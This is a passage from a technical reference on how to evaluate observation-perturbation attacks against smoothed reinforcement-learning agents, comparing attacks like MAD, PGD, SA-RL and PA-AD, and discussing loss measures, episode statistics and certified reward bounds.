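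DAPGD is also more similar to MAD than it looks from its formula. If a perturbation moves the mean of a Gaussian policy but not its covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is one eighth of MAD's sum. Both attacks then have the same gradient signs, and with the same steps they find the same perturbation. DAPGD can improve on MAD only when the policy's standard deviation depends on the observation. S-PPO ignores the standard deviations in testing, so there is little reason to expect DAPGD to beat MAD against it. Duan and colleagues did not include MAD or any learned attacker in their comparison, and none of their agents was smoothed.

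### Adding noise made no clear difference against S-PPO

Smoothed attacks did better against S-DQN, so one would expect the same against S-PPO. Sun and colleagues tested this with four attacks on two robots. They call Robust Sarsa "Min-RS". The table shows the agent's reward under each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Walker, ordinary | Walker, smoothed | Hopper, ordinary | Hopper, smoothed |
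|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 4,386 | 4,637 | 2,765 | 2,910 |
| Min-RS | 3,203 | 3,225 | 1,049 | 1,057 |
| SA-RL | 944 | 949 | 995 | 979 |
| PA-AD | 1,077 | 1,224 | 1,190 | 1,114 |

The ordinary version left the agent with less reward in six of the eight comparisons. If each version were equally likely to win each comparison, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time, so the count alone doesn't show that ordinary attacks are better. Sun and colleagues average the reward over 50 episodes but don't report how much it varied between them. If the standard deviation between episodes were 500, the averages for two equally strong attacks would typically differ by about 100 points, which is more than the difference in five of the eight comparisons.

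Several explanations are possible, but they are all hypotheses, because Sun and colleagues tested none of them and don't describe how the noise enters most of these attacks.

PPO's tolerance of noise may be one reason. If the joint forces change almost linearly over distances of about $\sigma = 0.2$, the gradient at the clean observation is close to the average gradient over the noise, so both attacks find nearly the same perturbation. A tester can check this by comparing the two gradients on stored observations.

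The median may also help the ordinary attack. For a linear network, the median output over the noisy copies equals the output on the clean observation, so an attack on the clean output targets the action the smoothed agent takes. Measuring how far the median lies from the clean output would test this.

Sun and colleagues may have trained the "ordinary" SA-RL attacker against the complete S-PPO agent, including its noise. The attacker would then have already learned to cope with the noise, which would fit the differences of only 5 and 16 points. Training one attacker against the smoothed agent and another against the bare network would settle the question.

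MAD is the only attack whose smoothed version was clearly weaker on both robots, possibly because of its objective. Suppose one perturbation moves a joint's force by 0.3 on every noisy copy, while another moves it by +0.5 on half the copies and −0.5 on the other half. The average squared change is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so a smoothed MAD that averages over single copies scores the second higher, even though the second leaves the median roughly unchanged. A better objective would measure how far the median or mean over the copies moves.

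Sun and colleagues used only the ordinary versions for their main S-PPO results. Whatever causes the small differences, a tester should run both versions and keep the one that leaves the agent with less reward.

### One learned attacker can be badly wrong

On Humanoid, S-PPO earned 6,956 without an attack, 6,785 under SA-RL, and 265 under PA-AD with the same budget. Testing with SA-RL alone would have made it look almost immune. An ordinary PPO agent on this robot earned 3,074 under SA-RL and 1,766 under the simple MAD attack, so SA-RL was the weaker attack there too. The SA-RL attacker had evidently not learned to use its 376-number perturbation well.

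An S-PPO agent trained against a learned attacker earned a reward of 5,010 on Walker under the SA-RL attack, more than the 4,897 it earned without an attack. Leaving every observation unchanged would have kept the reward at about 4,897, so the SA-RL attacker had learned nothing useful. Robust Sarsa cut the same agent's reward to 2,170.

A weak attacker can also lead to a wrong conclusion about the defence. On Walker, S-PPO scored 2,853 points under SA-RL at $\sigma = 0.1$ but only 944 at $\sigma = 0.2$, which suggests that more noise made the agent much more fragile. Under PA-AD it scored 822 and 1,077, so it did better with more noise. The SA-RL attacker at $\sigma = 0.1$ was probably poorly trained.

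No single attack is reliably the strongest. Sun and colleagues tested four attacks on 18 agents in Walker and 18 in Hopper. By this reference's count, SA-RL left the least reward in 14 of these 36 cases, PA-AD in 12, Robust Sarsa in 10 and MAD in none. A tester who ran only PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues call the state of the art, would have missed the strongest attack in two thirds of the cases.

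### Thousands of attackers for one victim

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each of their 24 agents (eight training methods on three robots). Earlier evaluations had used 30, 50 or 216.

| Attack | Settings | Attackers, with three seeds each | CPU-hours per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |

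The numbers of settings were calculated for this reference from the published search grids. The grids for all three attacks included learning rates from 0.0001 to at least 0.005, and the Robust Sarsa grid also varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained for 2 million steps, as long as the victims. Robust Sarsa trained for 1 million steps, or 200,000 when $\lambda$ was zero. Each attacker then played 1,000 episodes. In total, this took about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting the runs that selected the victims.

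Andam and colleagues say they trained so many attackers because learned attacks are sensitive to their hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. However, they don't publish how the reward varied across settings or seeds, so readers can't tell whether 50 well-chosen attackers would have found nearly the same weaknesses, or whether even 2,328 were too few.

Their final results suggest that tuning narrows the gaps between methods. For 12 of the 24 victims, the rewards left by the three attacks were within 10% of each other. The gaps were larger for the other 12. One Walker agent, for example, kept 3,108 points under SA-RL but 1,603 under PA-AD. Robust Sarsa, which needs the least computation of the three, reduced reward the most for 13 victims, SA-RL for eight and PA-AD for three. These counts were also made for this reference. PA-AD was the strongest attack least often even though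 it had the most attackers, so it is worth trying several methods even after a large search with one.

None of these victims was smoothed, and smoothing makes training an attacker slower. At the speed that Sun and colleagues measured on Walker, S-PPO with 100 noisy copies takes 5.2 hours just to choose its actions over 2 million steps. Repeating the 1,896 SA-RL and PA-AD runs against one such agent would take almost 10,000 hours. With five copies, each run would take 1.2 hours. We calculated these times from the published speeds.

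### Rules for training attackers

These results suggest a procedure that a tester with limited computing time can follow.

1. **Run the cheap attacks first.** Random noise and MAD set a mark that every learned attacker has to beat. If a learned attacker leaves more reward than MAD, the tester should retrain it or discard it.
2. **Train against the complete smoothed agent.** To save time, the attacker can train against a version with five noisy copies, as long as the final test uses the deployed sample count.
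3. **Use at least three methods.** Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD fail for different reasons. On robots with large observations, such as Humanoid, PA-AD deserves a larger share of the time because its search is so much smaller.
4. **Vary the learning rate and the seed before anything else.** A tester can train many settings briefly and continue only the most promising ones. Training should go on until the victim's reward stops falling, which may take as many steps as the victim's own training.
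5. **Retest the winner on new episodes.** The lowest of many averages is partly luck. If 600 equally strong attackers play 50 episodes each, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes, the best of them will appear about 220 points stronger than it is.
6. **Show how the result depends on the number of attackers.** If the lowest reward is 2,000 after 50 attackers, 1,500 after 100 and 1,100 after 200, the search is clearly unfinished. If it has hardly moved since the fiftieth, more attackers of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the remaining time is better spent on a different method.

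## Measure an attack by the reward it removes

Testing the attacks gives an average reward for play without an attack and one for each attack at each budget. Readers usually want a single figure. Sun and colleagues, for example, claim that their smoothed attacks are "1.89× more effective" than existing attacks at lowering the rewards of smoothed agents. That figure depends heavily on one of three games, and each reward behind it is averaged over only five episodes.

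### Ways to state the loss

Let $C$ be the clean reward and $A$ the reward under attack. The absolute loss, $C - A$, is easy to interpret within one game, but its average across games is not meaningful. S-PGD, the version of PGD that includes the agent's noise, removes 2 points from S-DQN in Pong and 47,480 in RoadRunner, so the average of the two depends almost entirely on RoadRunner.

Percentage loss, $(C - A)/C$, has no units, but it works only if a reward of zero means total failure. In Pong the worst result is −21, so an agent that falls from 20.4 to −21 loses 203%. On the Ant robot, PA-AD reduced an ordinary PPO agent's reward from 6,141 to −1,817, a loss of 130%. Percentage loss can also make a poor agent look good. On Walker, a PPO agent trained with the RADIAL method earned 2,221 without an attack and 2,230 under MAD, so it lost nothing. S-PPO lost 4% under the same attack but still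 earned 4,386, about twice as much.

A normalized loss replaces zero with a floor $F$, the reward that counts as total failure:

$$L = \frac{C - A}{C - F}$$

With $F = -21$, a fall from 20.4 to 18.4 in Pong is a loss of 2/41.4, or 4.8%. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference points. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard set of Atari tests, gives the example of dividing scores by what random play earns. Random play earns almost nothing in Freeway, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 become thousands.

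The maximum of the scale is also a choice. In their summary tables, Sun and colleagues divide by the best clean reward of any agent instead of each agent's own, so a weak agent can't get a full score just by keeping its low reward under attack. For Walker, though, their published averages fit a maximum of 5,010, the reward one agent earned under attack (calculated for this reference).

Testers who run several attacks often report the worst reward, which is the lowest reward the agent gets under any of them. This figure is hard to interpret without a list of the attacks and the effort that went into each, because adding another attack can lower it but never raise it. It also depends on whether the tester averages across tasks before or after taking the lowest reward. For a PPO agent called SGLDPPO, Sun and colleagues averaged each attack's normalized reward over Walker and Hopper and then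 took the lowest average, 0.266. But PA-AD was the strongest attack on Walker, and SA-RL was the strongest on Hopper. By this reference's calculation, taking the lowest reward on each robot before averaging gives 0.216, which is closer to what an attacker who can choose a different attack for each robot would achieve.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes the Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a measure that doesn't depend on any attack. At each step, the tester computes lower and upper bounds on each action's score under any perturbation within the budget. An action counts as possible if its upper bound is at least the highest lower bound among all the actions. The agent then takes the possible action that its network scores lowest on the true observation, and the game continues.

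The earlier Pong scores were 1.30 for "up", 1.28 for "stay" and 0.90 for "down". If a perturbation can move each score by 0.05, "up" and "stay" are possible, and the agent stays. If it can move each score by 0.25, "down" is also possible, and the agent moves down. The result can be too pessimistic, because loose bounds include actions that no real perturbation could cause. It can also be too optimistic, because the action with the lowest score now is not always the most harmful one later. The method works only for discrete actions, and for a smoothed agent the tester would need bounds on the vote or the average score instead of on one run of the network.

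### The area under the curve

All the figures so far describe a single budget. Mohan and colleagues summarize a whole range of budgets by the area under the curve of reward against budget, divided by the area the agent would have with no attack:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}\, C}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} A(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

A value of 1 means the attacks removed no reward on average. The table applies this measure to three agents in Freeway. The rewards come from Sun and colleagues, who used S-PGD on the two agents with noise and ordinary PGD on the third. The areas were calculated for this reference.

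| Agent | Clean | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN | 34.0 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 28.0 | 20.4 | 6.6 | 0.78 |
| RadialDQN | 32.6 | 33.0 | 28.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 0.80 |
| RadialDQN with noise | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 1.00 |

S-DQN's area of 0.78 doesn't show its steep drop at a budget of 0.05. The ranking also depends on the largest budget tested. If that budget is 0.04, S-DQN has a larger area than RadialDQN, 0.88 against 0.85. The agent with a perfect area plays worst without an attack.

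Negative rewards cause the same trouble here as they do for percentage loss. In Pong, RadialDQN wins easily up to a budget of 0.02 and loses nearly every point from 0.03 on. Its area is 0.00 with raw scores and 0.50 with scores counted from −21. In a simulated spacecraft-landing task, Mohan and colleagues report areas of 1.28 to 1.47 for an undefended PPO agent and about −16.6 for the same agent with one of the defences. They warn that the values above 1 do not show genuine robustness, because the agent played little better than chance even without an attack and small perturbations sometimes helped it. Its clean reward was probably close to zero, and dividing by it would explain the extreme values.

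### Where "1.89 times" comes from

Sun and colleagues compared two ordinary attacks with their smoothed versions on S-DQN, all with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. These are the rewards:

| Game | No attack | PGD | S-PGD | PA-AD | S-PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

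Normalized losses reproduce the published averages when the floor is −21 in Pong and 0 in the other games. The figures for single games were calculated for this reference.

| Game | PGD | S-PGD | PA-AD | S-PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.4% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Freeway | 5.9% | 80.6% | 41.8% | 61.8% |
| RoadRunner | 62.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 23.6% | 61.8% | 48.1% | 55.4% |

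Sun and colleagues publish two ratios, 2.62 (61.8 divided by 23.6) and 1.15 (55.4 divided by 48.1). They don't explain the 1.89, but it matches the mean of the two ratios, 1.885, when rounded.

Other reasonable ways of combining the same rewards give smaller numbers. Dividing the total loss from both smoothed attacks by the total loss from both ordinary ones gives 1.63. A tester who has already run PGD and PA-AD would probably care most about how much the smoothed attacks add. Taking the lower of the PGD and PA-AD rewards in each game gives an average loss of 48.1%. Also running the two smoothed attacks raises this to 61.8%, or 1.29 times as much. In this test, the whole gain comes from S-PGD's result in Freeway, where it beat the learned attack S-PA-AD.

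The result also depends on which games are in the average. The next table, also calculated for this reference, shows the result with one game left out at a time.

| Games in the average | S-PGD against PGD | S-PA-AD against PA-AD | Mean of the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.6 | 1.15 | 1.9 |
| Without Pong | 2.6 | 1.14 | 1.9 |
| Without Freeway | 1.6 | 1.02 | 1.3 |
| Without RoadRunner | 10.3 | 1.50 | 5.9 |

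If Freeway is excluded, including the noise makes almost no difference to PA-AD. If RoadRunner is excluded, S-PGD looks ten times as strong as PGD, mainly because ordinary PGD removes so little reward in Pong and Freeway that the ratio has a tiny denominator. The raw rewards support the claim that ordinary PGD can badly understate how fragile S-DQN is, but they don't support "1.89 times" as a general property of smoothed attacks.

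### Floors and ceilings

In RoadRunner, PA-AD and S-PA-AD both reduce S-DQN's reward to zero. One attack may be much stronger than the other, but the test can't detect the difference because the reward can't fall any further. This floor effect also distorts the average, because the game adds a 100% loss to both sides of the ratio and pulls it towards 1.

A budget of 0.05 is too large to separate strong attacks in RoadRunner but too small in Pong, where none of the four attacks lowers S-DQN's score by more than two points. Freeway is the only game where a better attack can produce a clearly better result at this budget, which is why Freeway dominates the 1.89.

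The remedy is to choose budgets for each game at which the attacks remove some but not all of the reward. Under S-PGD, S-DQN scores 23,320 points in RoadRunner at a budget of 0.01 and 3,460 at 0.02. Either budget would have been better for comparing S-PGD with ordinary PGD, but Sun and colleagues report ordinary PGD's results on S-DQN only at 0.05.

A tester can also compare attacks by the budget each needs to remove half of the reward. Interpolating between the published rewards gives a budget for S-PGD of just under 0.01 in RoadRunner and about 0.042 in Freeway, while in Pong 0.05 is not nearly enough. If ordinary PGD needed 0.03 in RoadRunner, it would need about three times the budget of S-PGD to do the same damage. This comparison has no floor effect and means the same thing in every game. However, it requires testing each attack at several budgets, and the result is ambiguous if the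 measured reward goes back up as the budget grows.

### Policies that ignore the picture

RadialDQN with noise probably keeps its 22.2 points in Freeway because the noise makes it choose the same action every time. The same seems to be true of SADQN with noise, which stays between 21.6 and 22.8 at every budget, and of WocaRDQN with noise, which scores 22.2 throughout. We can check this explanation against the rules of the game.

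The player guides a chicken across a ten-lane road and can wait, move up or move down. According to *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the only reward is one point for reaching the top. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) adds that a car knocks the chicken back instead of ending the game, and that a game lasts two minutes and 16 seconds. A player who always holds the joystick up will therefore get hit often but keep making progress, while one who only waits or moves down never scores.

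*The Arcade Learning Environment* reports how much the best single action earns in each game. In Freeway it earns 21.0, or 22.5 if 5% of the moves are random, while completely random play earns 0.0. The action that earns 21.0 must be "up", since no other can score, and 22.2 lies between 21.0 and 22.5. The set-ups differ in details such as how often the agent acts, so an exact match would be a coincidence, but the scores are close enough to make "always up" by far the best explanation. It also explains the identical averages and spreads, because agents that make the same moves from the same five starting positions get the same five scores.

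Changing the picture cannot affect a policy that doesn't use it, so $A = C$ for every attack and budget, and each measure of loss is zero.

An agent that scores about 22 without an attack isn't necessarily immune, however. The ordinary DQN with noise also scores 22.2, but S-PGD lowers this to 0.0 with a budget of only 0.01. The noise alone apparently made the agent always move up, but a deliberate perturbation could still change its actions.

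Agents without noise can score at the same level under attack. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), SADQN scores between 19.3 and 21.9 in Freeway under four attacks, with budgets from 10/255 to 20/255. RadialDQN stays at about 21.8 under one of these attacks, a variant of FGSM, but its score under PGD with 30 steps falls from 19.9 to 7.9 as the budget grows. A score that stays near 22 may therefore mean that the attack is stuck, and a better attack may lower the score further.

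These plateaus also affect averages over several games. At budgets of 0.02 and above, WocaRDQN with noise loses every point in Pong and scores 0 in RoadRunner, yet its normalized average is 0.218, all of it from the 22.2 points in Freeway, which count as 0.65 of a perfect score. RadialDQN without noise averages 0.210 at a budget of 0.05, slightly less than an agent gets for holding the joystick up in Freeway and failing completely in the other games.

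A better floor for Freeway is therefore the reward of the best fixed action, about 22. With this floor, the normalized loss measures how much of the benefit of seeing the screen an attack removes. S-DQN gains 11.8 points from seeing the screen (34.0 minus 22.2) and keeps 9.8 of them under ordinary PGD. Under S-PGD it scores far below the floor, so it would do better by repeating the best fixed action. For RadialDQN with noise, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is more useful than "no loss" because it shows that the agent gains nothing from the screen that an attack could remove.

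Outside Atari, a tester may not know in advance what a fixed action earns, but one run per action is enough to find this floor. The tester can also show the agent the same stored picture at every step and see whether its reward changes. Mohan and colleagues report a PPO agent for a highway driving task with an area of exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence. Two of those defences cut another agent's area in the same task to less than a third. Mohan and colleagues describe the task as largely robust to attacks, but a PPO agent that always takes the same action would produce the same results, and one run with a fixed picture could distinguish the two explanations.

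### Luck in a handful of episodes

Sun and colleagues average each Atari score over five episodes, while *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), which introduced WocaRDQN, averages over 1,000. If the standard deviation between episodes is 2.2 points, the average is typically off by about 1.0 points with five episodes and 0.07 with 1,000.

To show how much luck could matter, the table gives 95% intervals for how many more points the agent keeps under the ordinary attack than under the smoothed one. We calculated these intervals for this reference from the published spreads, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores.

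| Comparison | Game | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and S-PGD | Pong | 1.0 | −2.4 to 4.4 |
| PGD and S-PGD | Freeway | 25.4 | 22.3 to 28.5 |
| PA-AD and S-PA-AD | Pong | 0.8 | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| PA-AD and S-PA-AD | Freeway | 6.8 | 3.8 to 9.8 |

The differences in Freeway are real for this agent, but those in Pong could easily be luck. A tester would need almost 90 episodes with each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point in Pong.

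Such intervals can understate uncertainty. In RoadRunner, all five episodes under S-PGD ended with zero points, so the interval shrinks to a single number. But five zeros in a row are quite possible even if the agent scores in some episodes. At 95% confidence, five zeros only rule out that the agent scores in more than about 45% of episodes.

The same kind of calculation gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 3.2 for the ratio of 2.62. This range covers only random variation between episodes. It leaves out the choice of games, which moved the ratio between 1.6 and 10.3, and randomness in training.

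Variation between training runs matters if the claim is about a method instead of one agent. Sun and colleagues trained each kind of PPO agent 15 times because the results vary so much, and they report a median agent over 50 episodes. They chose this agent by its clean reward and its rewards under MAD and Robust Sarsa, the two attacks that need less computation. They then ran the two learned attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, only on that agent, so its rewards under them are not medians across the 15 agents. Another of the 15 might have done much better or much worse under these attacks.

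Even a true median can hide a serious weakness. If eight of 15 agents keep 3,000 points under attack and seven keep 200, the median is 3,000, even though almost half of the training runs produced an agent that fails under attack. For the Atari agents, the paper doesn't describe any repeated training.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured how misleading a few training runs can be in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew small samples from these runs, treating each sample as the results of a separate paper. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs, but estimating the median score precisely took 50 to 100. In one case, the median from five runs was 0.03 away from the median from 100 runs, while the algorithm's whole improvement over a rival was 0.08.

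Their main recommendation is to report an interval, which they compute with a stratified bootstrap. For a comparison of two attacks on one agent, a tester could apply it like this:

1. Record the reward of every episode, say 100 for each game and each attack, and 100 without an attack.
2. From each group of 100, draw 100 rewards at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
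3. Compute the final figure, such as the difference in average loss, from these redrawn rewards.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The redrawing happens separately within each game, so every game keeps its weight. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the method's intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The method is less useful for a single game with few runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data than Student's t, the method behind the table above. Student's t requires a check that its assumptions hold, and five scores are too few to judge the shape of a distribution.

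To limit the influence of outliers, Agarwal and colleagues also recommend an average that drops the lowest and highest quarter of all scores. This suits attacks less well, because the lowest scores in a robustness test are often the most important ones. With only three games, this average would also give Freeway more than half of the weight in the S-PGD results, because most of the scores it drops are zeros in RoadRunner and high scores in Pong.

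Their performance profile, which shows the share of runs above each possible score, is more helpful here. The same curve drawn over episodes instead of runs would distinguish an agent that always scores about 10 in Freeway from one that scores 20 half of the time and 0 otherwise. Mohan and colleagues' software library offers a shorter summary, the conditional value at risk, which is the average score in the worst few per cent of episodes. With five episodes, the average of the worst fifth is the score of a single game.

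### How to report the result

It is safest to report the rewards themselves before any summary of them. For each game, a report should give the clean reward and the reward under every attack at several budgets, including one where the strongest attack removes about half of the reward. It should also give the lowest possible score, the score of the best fixed action, the number of episodes and the intervals. If the claim is about a training method, the report should show these figures for every trained agent.

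A hundred episodes per reward is a reasonable target. At the 46 minutes per episode estimated earlier for a careful attack on S-DQN, that takes about 77 hours for each attack and budget, but the episodes can run in parallel. Ordinary and smoothed attacks should start from the same set of game positions, with separate random numbers for the agent's noise and the attacker's. The tester should also publish every episode's reward so that others can compute the measures they prefer. This follows the advice of Agarwal and colleagues to publish all runs.

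If a single number is unavoidable, the best choice is the normalized loss under the strongest attack in each game, reported with the floor and the separate results for each game. A ratio between two attacks should always appear with both losses, since losses of 2% against 1% and 80% against 40% both make one attack "twice as effective" as the other.

Here is such a report for S-DQN in Freeway, as complete as the published results allow. The interval and the halving budget were calculated for this reference.

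| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent | S-DQN, $\sigma = 0.1$, apparently five noisy copies per action |
| Clean reward | 34.0 in all five episodes |
| Lowest possible score, best fixed action | 0, about 22 |
| Reward under ordinary attacks, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.05 | PGD 32.0, PA-AD 19.8 |
| Reward under smoothed attacks, same budget | S-PGD 6.6, S-PA-AD 13.0 |
| 95% interval for the lowest reward | 3.5 to 9.7 |
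| Normalized loss under the strongest attack, floor 0 | 81% |
| Budget at which S-PGD halves the reward | About 0.042 |
| Ordinary PGD at smaller budgets | Not reported |
| Worst episodes, repeated training | Not reported |

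## Check the attack against the certified lower bound

An attack gives an upper estimate of an agent's worst-case reward, because at least one attacker can push the reward that low. A certificate gives a lower estimate, because no attacker within the budget can push the reward below it. If an agent keeps 18 points under the best known attack and has a certificate for 17, a better attack could remove at most one more point. If the certificate is for 3 points, a better attack might remove another 15.

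The comparison is valid only if both numbers are for the same agent, budget and statistic. For RoadRunner, Sun and colleagues report a score of 0 for S-DQN under S-PGD and a certified bound of 18,001. These results are consistent because the attack's budget was hundreds of times larger than the certified one. A correct certificate for the median can also be higher than the mean reward under attack. For example, an agent that scores 30 in 60% of its games and 0 in the others has a median of 30 but a mean of 18.

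If everything matches and the attack still pushes the reward below the certified bound by more than chance would explain, there is an error. The attack may exceed its budget or use noise it should not have access to, or the certificate may be wrong. Wu and colleagues ran this check with PGD on their CROP agents, and the rewards under attack never fell below the bounds.

### The guarantee for a whole episode

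Suppose a policy-smoothing agent, which acts on one noisy copy per step, succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks. Success can mean any yes-or-no outcome of the episode, such as winning a round of Pong or scoring at least 20 points. Kumar and colleagues proved that under any attack with a total $\ell_2$ budget $B$, the agent still succeeds with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

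The proof turns every possible attacker into a very simple one that spends all of $B$ on a single number in the first observation. In outline:

1. Take one attacker and one complete record of an episode, including the total change $\eta_t = \delta_t + z_t$ to each observation. Compare how likely this record is with the attack and without it. The game and the agent respond to the altered observation in the same way whatever caused the change, so their probabilities cancel. Only the Gaussian terms remain, and the logarithm of the ratio is

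$$\sum_t \frac{2\,\eta_t \cdot \delta_t - \|\delta_t\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

2. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, the attack does the most damage if the agent succeeds on exactly the records with the lowest ratios. The proof assumes this worst case.
3. If the attacker has budget left at the last step, spending it can only lower the worst-case probability further.
4. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of a perturbation matters. Perturbations of length 0.03 and 0.04 at the last two steps do the same worst-case damage as a single one of length 0.05 at the earlier step. Repeating this merger moves the whole budget back to the first step.
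5. The problem now involves a single Gaussian number. The agent succeeds if this number is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and the attacker shifts it up by $B$, which gives the formula.

Because of step 4, reacting to earlier noise doesn't help the attacker in the worst case. The attacker can choose when and where to use its budget, but the total shift is still $B/\sigma$ standard deviations.

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the guaranteed chance of success falls quickly:

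| Chance of success without an attack | $B = 0.05$ | $B = 0.10$ | $B = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

For $p = 0.9$ and $B = 0.05$, for example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $B/\sigma = 0.5$, so the result is $\Phi(0.78) = 0.78$.

Applying the formula to each possible score gives a lower bound on the average reward. Suppose an agent scores at least one point with probability 0.99, at least two with probability 0.90, and never more than two. Its average is 0.99 + 0.90 = 1.89 points. With $B = 0.05$, the guaranteed average is 0.97 + 0.78 = 1.75 points.

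Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so Kumar and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 episodes and used a lower limit with 95% confidence. If the agent wins 9,000 of them, this limit is about 0.895, which barely changes the result. But even an agent that wins all 10,000 gets a certificate of only 0.82 at $B = 0.25$, because it might still have losses too rare to appear in the sample, and an attack could make them common.

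### One round of Pong, but not a full game

Kumar and colleagues compared the certified reward of their smoothed agents with the reward undefended agents earned under attack. The certified reward was higher in one-round Pong and Cartpole. The comparison holds even if their attack on the undefended agents was weak, since a stronger attack could only widen the difference.

The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong. The formula's worst case is a game in which one perturbation affects all later rewards, but rounds of Pong are almost independent. Little carries over after a point except the paddles' positions and the ball's momentum.

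An invented example shows how loose the formula can be. Suppose a game has 25 independent rounds, the agent wins each with probability 0.9, and $\sigma = 0.1$. An attacker with $B = 0.25$ can use a perturbation of size 0.05 in every round, because $0.05 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.25$. This lowers the chance of winning each round to 0.78 at worst, so the agent loses about three extra rounds on average. No other way of dividing $B$ among the rounds makes it lose more on average. The certificate for the whole game does not use the fact that the rounds are independent. If the agent reaches some target score 90% of the time without an attack, the certificate guarantees only that it will reach that score at least 11% of the time under attack.

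### A loose bound or a weak attack?

The smoothed agents kept far more reward under Kumar and colleagues' attack than their certificates guaranteed. A loose bound or a weak attack could explain the gap, and there is good evidence for both.

No better bound can follow from $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$ alone. Kumar and colleagues describe a one-step game in which the agent takes the right action only if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. An attacker who shifts this number by $B$ lowers the agent's chance of success to exactly the certified value. But a Pong agent that observes thousands of pixels over a hundred steps is unlikely to depend so completely on one direction, so its true worst case is probably better than the bound.

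The smoothed Freeway agents that appear to hold the joystick up all the time offer a rare chance to measure this looseness directly. No attack can lower their average of about 22 points, but Sun and colleagues certify only 19 to 20, so the gap of two or three points is due entirely to the certificate.

The attack also had clear faults, such as targeting the average score when the agent acts on a single noisy copy. In the one-step game with $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the threshold lies 0.128 above the clean value. If the scores of the two actions differ by the same amount on both sides of the threshold, the wrong action gets the higher average score once the shift exceeds 0.128. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm stops increasing the shift at that point, so the agent still succeeds about half the time. An attacker that used its whole budget of $B = 0.25$ would reduce the agent's chance of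 success to 0.11.

Before interpreting a gap between the attack's result and the certified bound, a tester should run the attack on a small agent like this one, for which the worst case is known. If the attack doesn't reach the bound there, it needs fixing. If it does, but stays far above the bound on the real agent, a loose bound is the more likely explanation, although the real agent may also be harder to attack, for example because its gradients are poor.

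### Certified radii for single actions

In S-DQN's version of the radius formula for classifiers, let $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ be the shares of votes for the top action and the runner-up among $m$ noisy copies. Sun and colleagues allow for sampling error by subtracting a margin $\Delta$ from the winner's share and adding it to the runner-up's:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_1 - \Delta) - \Phi^{-1}(\hat p_2 + \Delta)\right), \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

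Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error, 0.05 in their tests.

CROP averages scores instead of counting votes, so it has no shares to put into the formula. Wu and colleagues convert each average score $\bar Q$ into a number between 0 and 1 with

$$\frac{\bar Q - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

where $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores the network can give. These limits are estimates, and Sun and colleagues show how much depends on them. With average scores of 3 and −3, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 copies, the radius is 0.007 if the scores range from −10 to 10 but 0.086 if they range from −3.5 to 3.5.

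They warn that CROP will overstate the radius if the true range is wider than the estimate. This is true of an agent that averages raw scores, but Wu and colleagues clip every score to the estimated range before averaging, and the radius is valid for that clipped agent even if the estimate is poor. A tester should check that the deployed agent clips its scores in the same way. S-DQN's radius doesn't depend on an estimated range.

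The table gives some of the radii that Sun and colleagues report. The last row, calculated for this reference, is the highest radius that 100 copies can certify.

| Agent | Pong, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Freeway, $\sigma = 0.1$ | RoadRunner, $\sigma = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN on RadialDQN | 0.1044 | 0.1134 | 0.0576 |
| S-DQN on an ordinary DQN | 0.0619 | 0.0774 | 0.0502 |
| CROP on SADQN | 0.0615 | 0.0665 | 0 |
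| CROP on RadialDQN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
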